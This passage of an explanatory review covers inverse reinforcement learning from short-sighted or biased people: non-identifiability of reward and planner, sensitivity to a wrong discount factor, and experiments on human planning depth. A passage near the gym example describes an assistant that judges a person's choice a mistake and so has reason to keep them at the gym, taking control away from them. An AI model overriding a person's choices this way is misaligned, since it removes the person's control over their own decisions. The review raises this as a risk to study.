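| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person hated turning left, and did it for that reason |
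| Indifferent: outputs π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person wanted nothing |

The greedy planner counts as a perfect planner here, because doing what the person does earns the highest possible reward at every step.

A fourth pair reverses the true one. Suppose the person really looks three steps ahead for the best outcome and values the snack at 2 and the restaurant at 8. Someone who values them at −2 and −8, and who looks three steps ahead for the worst outcome, would behave identically in every possible corridor. But an assistant that believed this second description would try to keep the person away from all food.

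### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function generates the policy for any pair that fits, so the program for such a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each pair in the table can be produced by adding a few lines to that shortest policy program, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

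An explanation close to the minimum complexity can still be less probable than the true one. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely. The argument therefore also depends on the believable pair being more complicated than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer this second step as a conjecture. A believable pair has to specify which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. For example, it has to reflect that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy contains these habits but doesn't label them as mistakes. People also disagree about what is rational, so labeling the habits seems to require information that isn't in the policy.

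This step is weaker than the first, because an explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest available. If people run something like a planner on something like a reward function, the shortest program for their behaviour may well contain both.

This objection doesn't rule out the reversed pair. Turning the true pair into its reverse takes two minus signs, which add or save a few bits depending on the programming language. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help much either, because the indifferent planner takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the pairs in the table, but not hybrids that use one of these pairs in some situations and another in the rest.

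### Assuming that people plan sensibly

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest resource rationality as the missing assumption. An observer would assume that people use their limited time and effort sensibly, and build this into a prior over how long they think and how much detail they consider. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that this "may avoid" the problem.

The assumption that people use effort sensibly deals with some of the degenerate pairs. It excludes the perverse planner and the reversed pair, because a person who uses effort sensibly wouldn't use it to look for the worst outcome. It also counts against the indifferent pair, because a person who wants nothing has no reason to do anything tiring.

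But it doesn't exclude the greedy pair, because a planner that looks one step ahead and gets the highest possible reward every time is about as economical as a planner can be. To exclude the pair, an observer also has to restrict the reward function, for example by assuming that people care which food they get but not which way they turn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Without some limit on what people can want, an observer can't rule out that this person wanted only that exact sequence of purchases.

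Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this kind of reply. They accept that it could in theory provide a prior over planners, but expect this to be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that treating biases as efficient in the environment where humans evolved assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Knowing the horizon but not the reward

Most researchers avoid the degenerate pairs by allowing only planners of a known type, such as a person who looks between one and ten steps ahead and makes Boltzmann errors. This strong assumption may not be enough, because the reward function can remain ambiguous even when the observer knows exactly how far ahead the person looks.

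Suppose a walk has three stages, and the person looks two stages ahead. They can turn back before the first or second stage, which is worth 0, but after the second they have to finish. Here are two reward functions they might have:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | −4 | −3 |
| Second stage | 3 | 2 |
| Third stage | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| What the person foresees at the start (stages 1 and 2) | −1 | −1 |
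| What the person foresees after the first stage (stages 2 and 3) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The whole walk | −0.5 | 0.5 |

In both versions, the person compares the same totals with 0 at each decision, so they behave the same way and make errors at the same rate. An assistant that can see the whole walk should encourage them to go only if version B is true, but it couldn't learn which version is true by watching this person on this walk, however long it watched.

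*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a person's behaviour often isn't enough to determine the best policy for an assistant. The results cover tasks that are certain to end and any way of weighting later rewards, including a strict horizon and hyperbolic discounting. They assume that the observer knows the weighting, the error rate and the person's complete policy. If the person has a strict horizon of at least two steps, then in nearly every such task some other reward function produces the same behaviour but a different best policy for an assistant that discounts by a constant γ below 1. For an assistant that doesn't discount, the paper proves only that some tasks have this problem.

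This ambiguity matters because an assistant is useful to a short-sighted person mainly when it plans further ahead than they do. It does little harm if the assistant only needs to predict the person, since all the remaining reward functions lead to the same predictions.

### Watching more situations and more people

The observer could resolve the ambiguity about the walk by offering the third stage on its own, much as changing the distance to the restaurant helped in the corridor. Skalse and Abate's theorems concern one task at a time, so they don't rule this out.

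Observing behavior in more varied situations helps only if the observer has already limited which planners to consider. The reversed pair predicts the same behavior as the true one in every situation, so adding corridors cannot rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the older ambiguity in IRL, where watching a perfect planner in enough different environments reveals the reward function, except for its scale and an added constant.

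An observer can also compare people who want the same things but discount the future differently. Yao and colleagues simulated three such people in each of three small tasks and tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. A reward function could reproduce all three people's behaviour only under the true combination.

The result was very different with two people. In one of the tasks, for every pair of discount factors tested, a single reward function (apart from an added constant) reproduced both people's behaviour exactly. About 40% of these reward functions carried over badly to new tasks. An observer who guessed the discount factors wrongly would therefore have found one reward function that fit perfectly, with no sign that the guess was wrong.

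Extra people help because each one adds more equations than unknowns. In a task with 100 states and four actions, another person adds 400 equations, one for each action in each state, but only 100 unknowns. This approach relies on the extra information in Boltzmann-like errors. For people who never err, Yao and colleagues used a different algorithm, which put the people's discount factors in the right order but didn't recover their exact values.

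The result also depends on everyone wanting the same things. That assumption may be reasonable for doctors treating the same condition, but an observer trying to learn what one person wants can't take it for granted. Yao and colleagues left the case where people differ in both rewards and discount factors to future work.

### Short horizons that come from the method

A short planning horizon can fit a person's behaviour well just because data are scarce, so a good fit may reveal little about the person. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid world. They inferred rewards from part of the experts' behaviour using a range of lower discount factors, which correspond to shorter horizons. With both of the standard IRL methods they tested and every amount of data they tried,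 some lower discount factor matched the experts' actions in more states than 0.99 did.

The explanation is overfitting, which Jiang and colleagues also found in planners with limited experience. Here, the observer has too few examples of the expert's behaviour. Xu and colleagues prove a similar upper bound on the loss, and this bound is usually smallest at an intermediate discount factor.

The best value for the horizon was high when examples were very scarce, because looking further ahead helped the observer guess what the expert would do in states it hadn't seen. As the data grew, the best value fell sharply and then gradually rose again. A person's real foresight wouldn't change with the size of the dataset, so an observer should be suspicious of a fitted horizon that does. Another check is to simulate a far-sighted person, keep the amount of data the same, and see whether the fitted horizon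 still comes out short.

Xu and colleagues measured how often their method chose the expert's action, but didn't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. Their experiments therefore show that using a horizon shorter than the true one can improve predictions of behaviour, but not that it gives a better account of what someone wants.

Other researchers have shortened the horizon to save computing time. *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (MacGlashan and Littman, 2015) introduced "receding horizon" IRL, in which the observer's model plans h steps ahead and replans after each step. At h = 0 the method only copies actions, and with an unlimited horizon it becomes ordinary IRL. On a 30-by-30 grid, training took 8 seconds with h = 45 and 1.7 seconds with h = 6. The h = 6 model still reached the goal in all three tests, but it hit one or two obstacles each time, while the h = 45 model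 hit none.

The short-horizon model did well because its reward function made up for its lack of foresight. The experts' true reward changed abruptly from cell to cell, but the reward inferred with h = 6 rose smoothly towards the goal, closely resembling the amount of reward an expert could still collect from each cell. MacGlashan and Littman point out that with h = 1, a reward function shaped like the long-run values can reproduce far-sighted behaviour.

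In the corridor example, this would mean explaining a far-sighted person's walk to the restaurant as that of someone who looks one step ahead and finds each spot slightly more pleasant than the last. The explanation works until the restaurant closes, when it wrongly predicts that the person will keep walking to the far end. It is close to the greedy pair that Armstrong and Mindermann constructed, but here an ordinary learning algorithm found it. This was not a problem for MacGlashan and Littman, who wanted to reproduce behaviour with little computation, but it would be for an assistant that took the inferred reward to be what the person wants.

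### Is favouring the present a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that behaviour alone can't supply. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer who assumes that people are resource-rational, or that their planner belongs to a fixed family, is also making a normative assumption. The theorem shows that an observer needs some normative assumptions, but modest ones may be enough.

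In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only one pair of hidden cards could beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Her call could mean that she wants the money and trusts the odds, or that she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. An observer who could see that she calculated the odds from the cards and called because she was likely to win would naturally favor the first explanation. But the observer would have to assume that some process in her brain represents "likely to win".

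Short-sightedness makes this problem harder, because a person's judgements can conflict. Skalse and Abate describe someone who can buy a gym membership (worth −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before buying, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. At the gym, the person values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so going home looks better.

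A Naive person buys the gym membership but goes home without exercising, while a Sophisticated one foresees this and never buys. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises. They note that "better" no longer has a single meaning for these policies, because it depends on whether one judges them from before the purchase or from the gym. An observer who knew every choice the person would make still wouldn't know which standpoint to adopt.

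Hyperbolic discounting may also reflect a person's beliefs rather than a planning mistake or a preference. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, 2022) notes that it is optimal under certain beliefs about when a task will end. For example, if someone thinks a reward t days away has a 1/(1 + t) chance of still being available, they should divide its value by 1 + t.

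The earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 can test this explanation. Someone whose only worry is that the offer might disappear plans to wait for the larger payment. If the offer is still open on day 30, the same beliefs give it a 31/32 chance of lasting one more day, so the $110 is worth about $107 and they still wait. Taking the $100 at that point would count against this explanation, unless something had made them more worried.

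Other evidence can help show whether a choice reflects a planning limit. If someone changes course after a friend points out a later reward or works through the consequences with them, they probably hadn't taken it into account, since someone who had already considered the reward and cared little about it would have no reason to change. Paying to restrict one's own future choices suggests that a person regards giving in to temptation as a failure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to choices people make after longer thought.

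Such evidence narrows the question, but using it still requires judging which of a person's conflicting views should count. Someone who pays in advance to be held to a gym session may, just as sincerely, want to skip it when the time comes. People's considered views can also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

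An assistant still has to decide whether going home from the gym is a mistake or what the person wants. If it treats going home as a mistake, it has a reason to keep the person at the gym. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine that serves an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. If the assistant treats going home as what the person wants, it should help them cancel the membership.

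## What a wrong human model does to the inferred preferences

An observer can choose the right kind of planner and still get the details wrong, for example by assuming a discount factor of 0.91 for someone whose real one is 0.9. Every model of a person has such errors, so it matters whether a small one leads to only a small mistake about what the person wants. Some researchers found that the inferred preferences improve steadily as the human model does, while others proved that even the smallest error can make them worthless.

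### When guessing beats inferring

Experimenters can't choose their participants' biases or look up a real person's reward function to check an inference against it, so Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated the people in their experiments for *Human irrationality*. They altered value iteration to produce eight kinds of bias. Three were forms of myopia: a strict planning horizon, a low discount factor and hyperbolic discounting. The others included overestimating the chance of good outcomes.

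Chan and colleagues began with 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched a simulated person for up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule. They scored the observer by *log loss*, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function. An observer who ignores the behaviour gives every reward function a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 4.2. An observer who becomes confident in a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a loss of 6.9.

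Treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, which assumes that all their mistakes are random, gave much worse results than using the correct model. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour altogether.

In the corridor, for example, suppose the restaurant is equally likely to be worth 1 or 10, and the person looks only three steps ahead, so they turn left in either case. An observer who knows the horizon keeps the probability of 10 at 50%. An observer who assumes full planning and Boltzmann errors with β = 1 expects someone who valued the restaurant at 10 to turn left about once in 3,000 times, so after a single left turn they lower that probability from 50% to 0.05%. This causes no loss if the restaurant is worth 1 and a loss of 7.7 if it is worth 10. The average loss is 3.8, compared with 0.7 for an observer who ignores the left turn.

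A roughly correct model may be enough to avoid this. Chan and colleagues also paired a person who had a strict horizon with an observer who assumed a low discount factor, and vice versa. Both observers assumed the wrong kind of myopia but inferred the rewards better than an observer who assumed Boltzmann noise. In the corridor, an observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.5, again with β = 1, lowers the probability of 10 only from 50% to 47%, because this observer correctly assumes that the distance influenced the person's left turn.

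### What a short-sighted driver gives away

Chan and colleagues found that seven of the eight biases, at some strength, made people's preferences easier to infer than those of perfect planners when the observer had the correct model. They had expected biased people to be harder to learn from.

The clearest example is a simulated driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The driver has one of four reward functions, which differ only in how much the driver cares about keeping up speed. The observer knows the driver's planning horizon and has to infer which reward function the driver has. *Information gain* is how far the average log loss falls below 1.386, the loss from treating all four as equally likely.

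| Driver's planning horizon | Information gain | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.562 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.004 | 25% |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars under all four reward functions, so watching them revealed almost nothing about which one they had. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, without foreseeing where this would lead. Splitting the four reward functions into two pairs gives an information gain of about 0.69, and separating one from the other three gives 0.56. Judging by the figures, the driver appears to have gone off the road under two of the reward functions at a horizon of 3, but under only one at a horizon of 5.

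Chan and colleagues point out that preferences that lead to the same good manoeuvre may call for different actions in new surroundings, so it can be useful to distinguish them. They even suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

A short horizon doesn't always help the observer, as the restaurant five steps down the corridor shows. It helps only when it makes people with different preferences behave differently and the observer has an accurate model of them. The driving results assume that the observer knows the horizon exactly.

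### Inferring a taste for donuts

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) describes how a wrong inference could lead an assistant to do harm. It models a dieter as two decision-making systems. The fast, automatic system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0. The slow, deliberate system 2 values the donut at −1 and the smoothie at 1. System 2 makes the choice, but overriding system 1 takes effort, with a penalty of ψ for each unit of reward that system 1 gives up.

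Choosing kale is therefore worth 1 − ψ to system 2, and choosing the donut is worth −1, so the person picks kale only if ψ is at most 2. The temptation is weaker when the snack is further away, because system 1 discounts the future more heavily. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the limit on ψ rises to 3.3 for a snack one step away and 5.4 for one two steps away. Someone with ψ = 5 would choose the donut if the snack were immediate or one step away, but would commit to kale if it were two steps away.

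The paper simulated such people on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, running 50 walks from each starting square. People who started close to the donut ate it, while those who started in the corner of the grid planned a detour around it to reach the kale. An observer who assumed a single rational planner with Boltzmann errors inferred that people liked donuts, because nothing else in that model could explain why they ate the donut when it was nearby. An assistant acting on this conclusion would offer them a donut when they would be better off with nothing.

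Calling this harmful assumes, as the paper does, that system 2's rewards are what the person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann say that normative assumptions like this can't be derived from behaviour.

An observer with the correct two-system model learned that only system 1 liked donuts. In one version of the model, system 1 anticipates that system 2 will override it later, and in another it doesn't. An observer who wrongly assumed no anticipation made the same error as the observer with the rational model, while one who wrongly assumed anticipation still got the order of the preferences right. Knowing the general type of bias often helped in Chan and colleagues' simulations, but it was not always enough here.

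### A theorem about unlucky data and a bound for ordinary cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* whether the error in the human model limits the error in the inferred rewards. They write the unknown numbers in the reward function as θ. In the corridor, the only unknown number is the value of the restaurant. The true value is θ\*, and the observer's estimate θ̃ is the value that makes the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model.

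They measure the model's error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the person's real policy π\* and the assumed policy π̃:

D = Σ π\*(a|s) ln( π\*(a|s) / π̃(a|s) ), summed over every action a

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree. If a person turns left 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is about 0.04.

Hong and colleagues first prove a negative result for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any human model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, they construct a person whose behavior stays within that limit of the model in every situation but whose preferences are very different from the inferred ones. The recorded actions are also the ones this person was most likely to take. The paper states that the squared error in θ exceeds half of the largest squared distance between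 any two candidate values. The proof guarantees only a quarter, which is still a large error, because the estimate might lie in the middle of the range.

Suppose the observer records a steering angle of 12.3 degrees. The proof constructs a driver who follows the model almost exactly, but is much more likely than the model predicts to choose angles within a tiny distance of 12.3. The range is so narrow that the driver's policy as a whole barely differs from the model, but the recorded action falls inside it. The observer, unaware of this quirk, attributes the action to preferences the driver doesn't have. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirk has to match exactly the actions the observer happened to record.

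Their second result is more hopeful, but it requires an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the log of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount c > 0. Roughly, this means that an action that has become less attractive as θ rises can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this assumption,

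average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is now the divergence averaged over the situations that the person actually encounters. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the squared error in the rewards.

The assumption is stronger than the chocolate example suggests. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where going up is best when the reward is low or high, but not when it is in between. A flat curve also breaks the assumption. When the restaurant is beyond a person's planning horizon, its value doesn't affect their choice, so the curve doesn't bend and the guarantee no longer holds. Even for a full planner in the corridor with β = 1, the curve is nearly flat once the restaurant is much better than the snack. If θ can be anything from 0 to 10, c is at most about 0.0003, so the multiplier 2/c is at least about 6,000.

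### What the bound gives for myopia

Hong and colleagues also work out how far a wrong discount factor can change behaviour. If the person's discount factor is γ\* and the model's is γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ̃ − γ\*| / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*) )

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. Suppose there are four actions, the largest reward is 1, and the observer assumes 0.99 for someone whose discount factor is 0.9. The top of the fraction is 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 = 0.72 and the bottom is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the limit is 720.

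The limit of 720 is too loose to be reassuring. Even a model that gave every action the person took a probability of only 1% would have a divergence of at most 4.6. The limit also has to be multiplied by 2/c before it applies to rewards. If the person's discount factor were 0.98, much closer to the assumed 0.99, the limit would still be 400. The formula shows that the divergence must shrink to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it provides little information about errors of a realistic size.

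### Tests on grids and in Lunar Lander

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. Hong and colleagues simulated myopic people on three small grids with a distant goal worth 3, a closer stopping point worth 1, and lava to avoid. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal and assumed that the person was noisily optimal with the correct discount factor. As the person's real discount factor moved away from the correct one, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually. The pattern was similar for simulated people who underestimated the risk of slipping.

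They then used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game in which Reddy and colleagues tested their assistant. The observer had to infer the landing pad's position from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their thrusters or were still learning the game. Again, small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred position.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing the game with simpler controls and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The observer's human model started as a near-optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of this network. As the model became more like the real players, the observer inferred the pad's position more accurately.

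This is the best evidence in the dispute that involves real behaviour, but the test was easy. The imitation network, which merged all ten players, stood in for the true human policy, and the observer had to infer only one number. Mixing in the human policy also moved the model straight towards the right answer, which a researcher improving a model by hand can't be sure of doing.

Better predictions don't guarantee better inferences about what people want, as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans warned in a February 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Long-term plans are one source of error. To an observer who assumes a short planning horizon, a student who revises every evening for a distant exam seems to enjoy revising.

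### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume unlimited data, so the observer knows the person's complete policy. The person uses planner g, but the observer assumes planner f and infers a reward function R for which f(R) equals the person's policy. Skalse and Abate call f *robust* to this mistake if every such R is equivalent to the true reward function. Their stricter standard of equivalence requires both reward functions to rank all policies in the same order, and their looser one requires only that they have the same best policies.

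The Boltzmann model passes the stricter test when only β is wrong. Doubling β affects a person's choices in the same way as doubling every reward, so the observer gets the scale of the rewards wrong but ranks policies correctly. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β did harm, but their observers had limited data. The Boltzmann model also passes the looser test for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. A person with a short horizon can fail this condition, since in the corridor they usually take the worse action. The model that assumes perfect planning isn't robust to any error.

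None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can do nothing, which is worth 0, or accept an offer that costs something now and brings a benefit one step later. Their discount factor is 0.9, and they accept just often enough to show that the offer is worth 1 to them. An observer who assumes 0.91 looks for a cost and a benefit that explain this:

| | Cost now | Benefit one step later | Value of the offer at γ = 0.91 | Value of the offer at γ = 0.9 |
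|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person wants | 8 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| What the observer may infer | 181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

The rewards in the second row fit the behaviour perfectly under the observer's model. But under the person's real discount factor, they make the offer bad, although the person considers it good. If the observer had used the correct discount factor, every combination of cost and benefit that fitted the behaviour would have made the offer worth 1, so it wouldn't have mattered which one the observer picked.

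The 2022 paper left open whether a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, answered this with a measure called the *STARC distance*. To compute it, they remove differences between two reward functions that don't affect how either one ranks policies, scale both to the same size, and take half the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the two functions rank policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

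Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This holds in every world where actions affect what happens next, and for perfect, Boltzmann and maximum-entropy planners. The theorem covers constant discount factors, and they left open whether something similar holds for hyperbolic discounting.

The theorem doesn't account for how large the benefit must be for a small error in the discount factor to mislead the observer. In the offer example, when the discount factors differ by 0.01, the inferred offer changes from good to bad only if the benefit is above 100. When they differ by 0.001, the benefit must be above 1,000. A more accurate discount factor therefore still allows misleading explanations, but only more extreme ones. If the observer knew that no benefit could be worth more than 20, then even with the 0.01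 gap, the inferred offer would be worth at least 0.8 by the person's real discount factor, close to the true value of 1.

### Wrong beliefs about the world

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an observer who is wrong about how the person thinks the world works. Suppose a person believes a shortcut succeeds half the time and considers it worth 1, while the observer assumes the person believes it succeeds 60% of the time. The observer could infer that success is worth 11 and failure −14, because 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 14 = 1. At the person's real belief of 50%, those rewards would make the shortcut worth −1.5. The result is a serious problem for models of limited vision and false beliefs.

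The observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. For example, someone might turn left because they never noticed the restaurant. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). According to Skalse and Abate, the paper shows that the error can be catastrophic.

Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns a model whose predictions are slightly off, with no specific cause for the error. Two people who very slightly prefer the restaurant and the snack, respectively, both turn right about half the time, so a tiny error in the model is enough to confuse them, even though they rank the two meals in opposite orders. A person who barely cares which meal they get loses little from getting the wrong one, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is,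 because it scales all reward functions to the same size.

### Why the results differ

Hong and colleagues' bound appears to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. The bound implies that the error in the inferred rewards goes to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the real one, but according to the theorem the error can stay large.

The offer shows why both can be true. The observer has two unknowns, a cost and a benefit, but sees only how often the person accepts. Raising both together in the right proportion leaves that frequency unchanged, so the probability curve is flat in that direction and strong log-concavity fails. If the observer already knows that the cost is 8 and assumes a discount factor of 0.91, they infer a benefit of 9.89 instead of 10, a negligible error. All of Hong and colleagues' tests were of this easier kind, with a single unknown number.

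| | Chan and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward functions considered | A short list, such as 4 or 64 | One unknown number in the tests | Every possible one |
| Measure of a bad inference | Low probability for the true reward function | Distance between the inferred and true numbers | Difference in how policies rank |
| Does one reward function fit best? | Not required | Assumed | Not assumed |
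| Type of result | Averages over simulations | A worst case, and an average under an assumption | Worst cases |

Skalse and Abate object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which they say is false in most real cases. They also object to measuring error by the numerical distance between the inferred and true rewards. Doubling every reward makes this distance large without changing what anyone should do, while a small change near zero can turn a liking into a dislike. Hong and colleagues concede that better measures exist. They chose theirs to allow for new surroundings, some of which can turn even a tiny error into a large loss.

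Neither side can guarantee that the inferred rewards will work in a new environment. As with the three-stage walk, an assistant that looks further ahead than the person can go wrong even when the human model is perfect. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same problem arises with constant discount factors. Suppose the observer correctly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for the person with the offer. The person's behaviour fits a loss of 8 followed by a gain of 10, but it also fits a gain of 181 followed by a loss of 200. An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.99 would value the offer at 1.9 in the first case and −17 in the second.

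How accurate the human model must be therefore depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their theorems may fail if the observer can rule out enough reward functions in advance. For example, if only one event carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong may do no harm. But an observer who rules out too many reward functions may exclude the one that describes what the person wants.

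They advise using IRL cautiously, examining the rewards it produces, and combining it with other kinds of data. An observer can also repeat the inference with several plausible human models. In the corridor, the inferred probability that the restaurant is worth 10 is 50% under a model with a three-step horizon and 0.05% under a full-planning model. When the results differ this much, an assistant should ask the person about the restaurant before bringing the snack.

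## Do limited-planning models predict real people's choices?

Most of the evidence about wrong human models comes from simulated people, whose planning the researchers programmed. Experiments with real participants can show which limits are worth modelling. Psychologists usually reward participants with points or money, so they know roughly what each outcome is worth and can compare several planners on the same choices. A model with a limited planning horizon should predict those choices better than perfect planning does, and better than other explanations of the same mistakes, such as noise, habit or a strong dislike of losses.

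### Giving up on a plan after a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked 46 participants to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, participants could press one of two keys to move to one of two other boxes, and each move won or lost them a fixed amount. They had to make between two and eight moves, which allowed up to 256 possible sequences. On half the trials they had to enter the whole sequence before making any move. The largest win was always 140, while the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the participant's group.

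For 77% of choices, a model that searched every sequence to the end gave the higher value to the move the participant made. Huys and colleagues also let the search stop early, with a fixed probability g at each step, and counted everything beyond that point as zero. On average, a reward d steps ahead then counts for (1 − g)^d of its value. With g = 0.2, a reward three steps ahead counts for about half. A constant discount factor of 1 − g gives the same formula, so someone whose horizon varies at random in this way can look exactly like someone who discounts.

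Random stopping described the choices better than full search. The fit improved again when the model had two stopping probabilities, one for large losses and one for all other moves. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss. Huys and colleagues call this *pruning*, because the person cuts off a branch of the decision tree without considering the moves that follow.

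Pruning can look like a strong dislike of losing. Suppose one sequence loses 70 and then wins 140, and another breaks even. Someone who stops thinking at the loss compares −70 with 0 and takes the second sequence. An observer who assumes full planning must conclude that losing 70 matters more to this person than winning 140. Huys and colleagues tested whether a dislike of losing explained the choices by fitting models that let each participant weigh wins and losses differently. Participants weighed the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal wins, but at that ratio a loss of 70 would only cancel a win of 98, not 140. Adding pruning improved the fit even when the model already had separate weights for wins and losses, whereas adding separate weights to the best pruning model did not.

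People also pruned when it cost them money. In the group with losses of 140, some sequence that avoided the large losses was always at least as good as any that included one, so pruning lost people no money. In the other two groups, pruning meant missing large wins, yet a model with separate settings for each group was no better than one with shared settings. If people always adjusted their planning to its benefits and drawbacks, the groups should have differed. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as a reflex, although a reflex could still save effort in life as a whole.

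Participants were also drawn to boxes that had paid off in the past, even when those boxes no longer could. One box led to the win of 140, and participants usually accepted a loss of 20 to get there. With only one move left, they couldn't collect the 140, and the other key would have won them 20, but they still moved to the box about 40% of the time. A model that combined pruning with this learned attraction matched 91% of choices. Huys and colleagues penalised models for extra parameters, but they fitted and scored them on the same participants, so the figure would probably be lower for new people.

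### Filling in the rest from habit

Anyone who stops planning early has to estimate the value of the steps they haven't examined. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people take this estimate from habit. They imagine the next few steps, then rely on how well things have usually turned out from there. Under this proposal, behavior ranges from pure habit, when someone plans zero steps ahead, to planning without habit, when they plan to the end.

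Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants made choices in three stages. They report that a weighted mixture of strategies with different planning depths fitted these choices better than any single strategy. They also cite the experiment as evidence that time pressure makes people plan fewer steps ahead.

In the corridor, habit would change what an observer can learn. Suppose a person with a three-step horizon has often eaten at the restaurant and remembers it as worth 8. Yesterday the cook left, and the person has read that the food is now worth 1. They look three steps to the right, use the remembered 8 as the value of what lies beyond, and go right. A model that ignores everything past three steps predicts that they go left. An observer who sees them go right could infer that they used to like the restaurant, but shouldn't conclude that they like it now.

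Huys and colleagues tested a similar idea in their own data by using the learned values of the boxes in place of the moves that participants hadn't examined, but the fit did not improve enough to justify the change. The results may differ because of the tasks. The number of remaining moves kept changing in their experiment, so a box's usual value was a poor guide to what participants could still earn from it.

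### Adjusting depth to the puzzle

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues tested whether people plan further ahead when a problem demands it. Participants traced a path through a grid on their phones and had to collect every gem within 60 seconds, without crossing the same point twice. They could undo part of a path, but this took time. The researchers recruited 160 people and analysed data from the 65 who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles.

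In this experiment, depth is the number of gems a person includes in a plan. A planner of depth 1 takes the shortest path to a single gem, then plans again. This solves some puzzles, but in others the nearest gem leads into a dead end. A planner of depth 5 finds the shortest path that collects five gems, follows it, and then plans the rest. Eluchans and colleagues built planners with depths from 1 to 8 and sorted the puzzles by the shallowest planner that could solve them.

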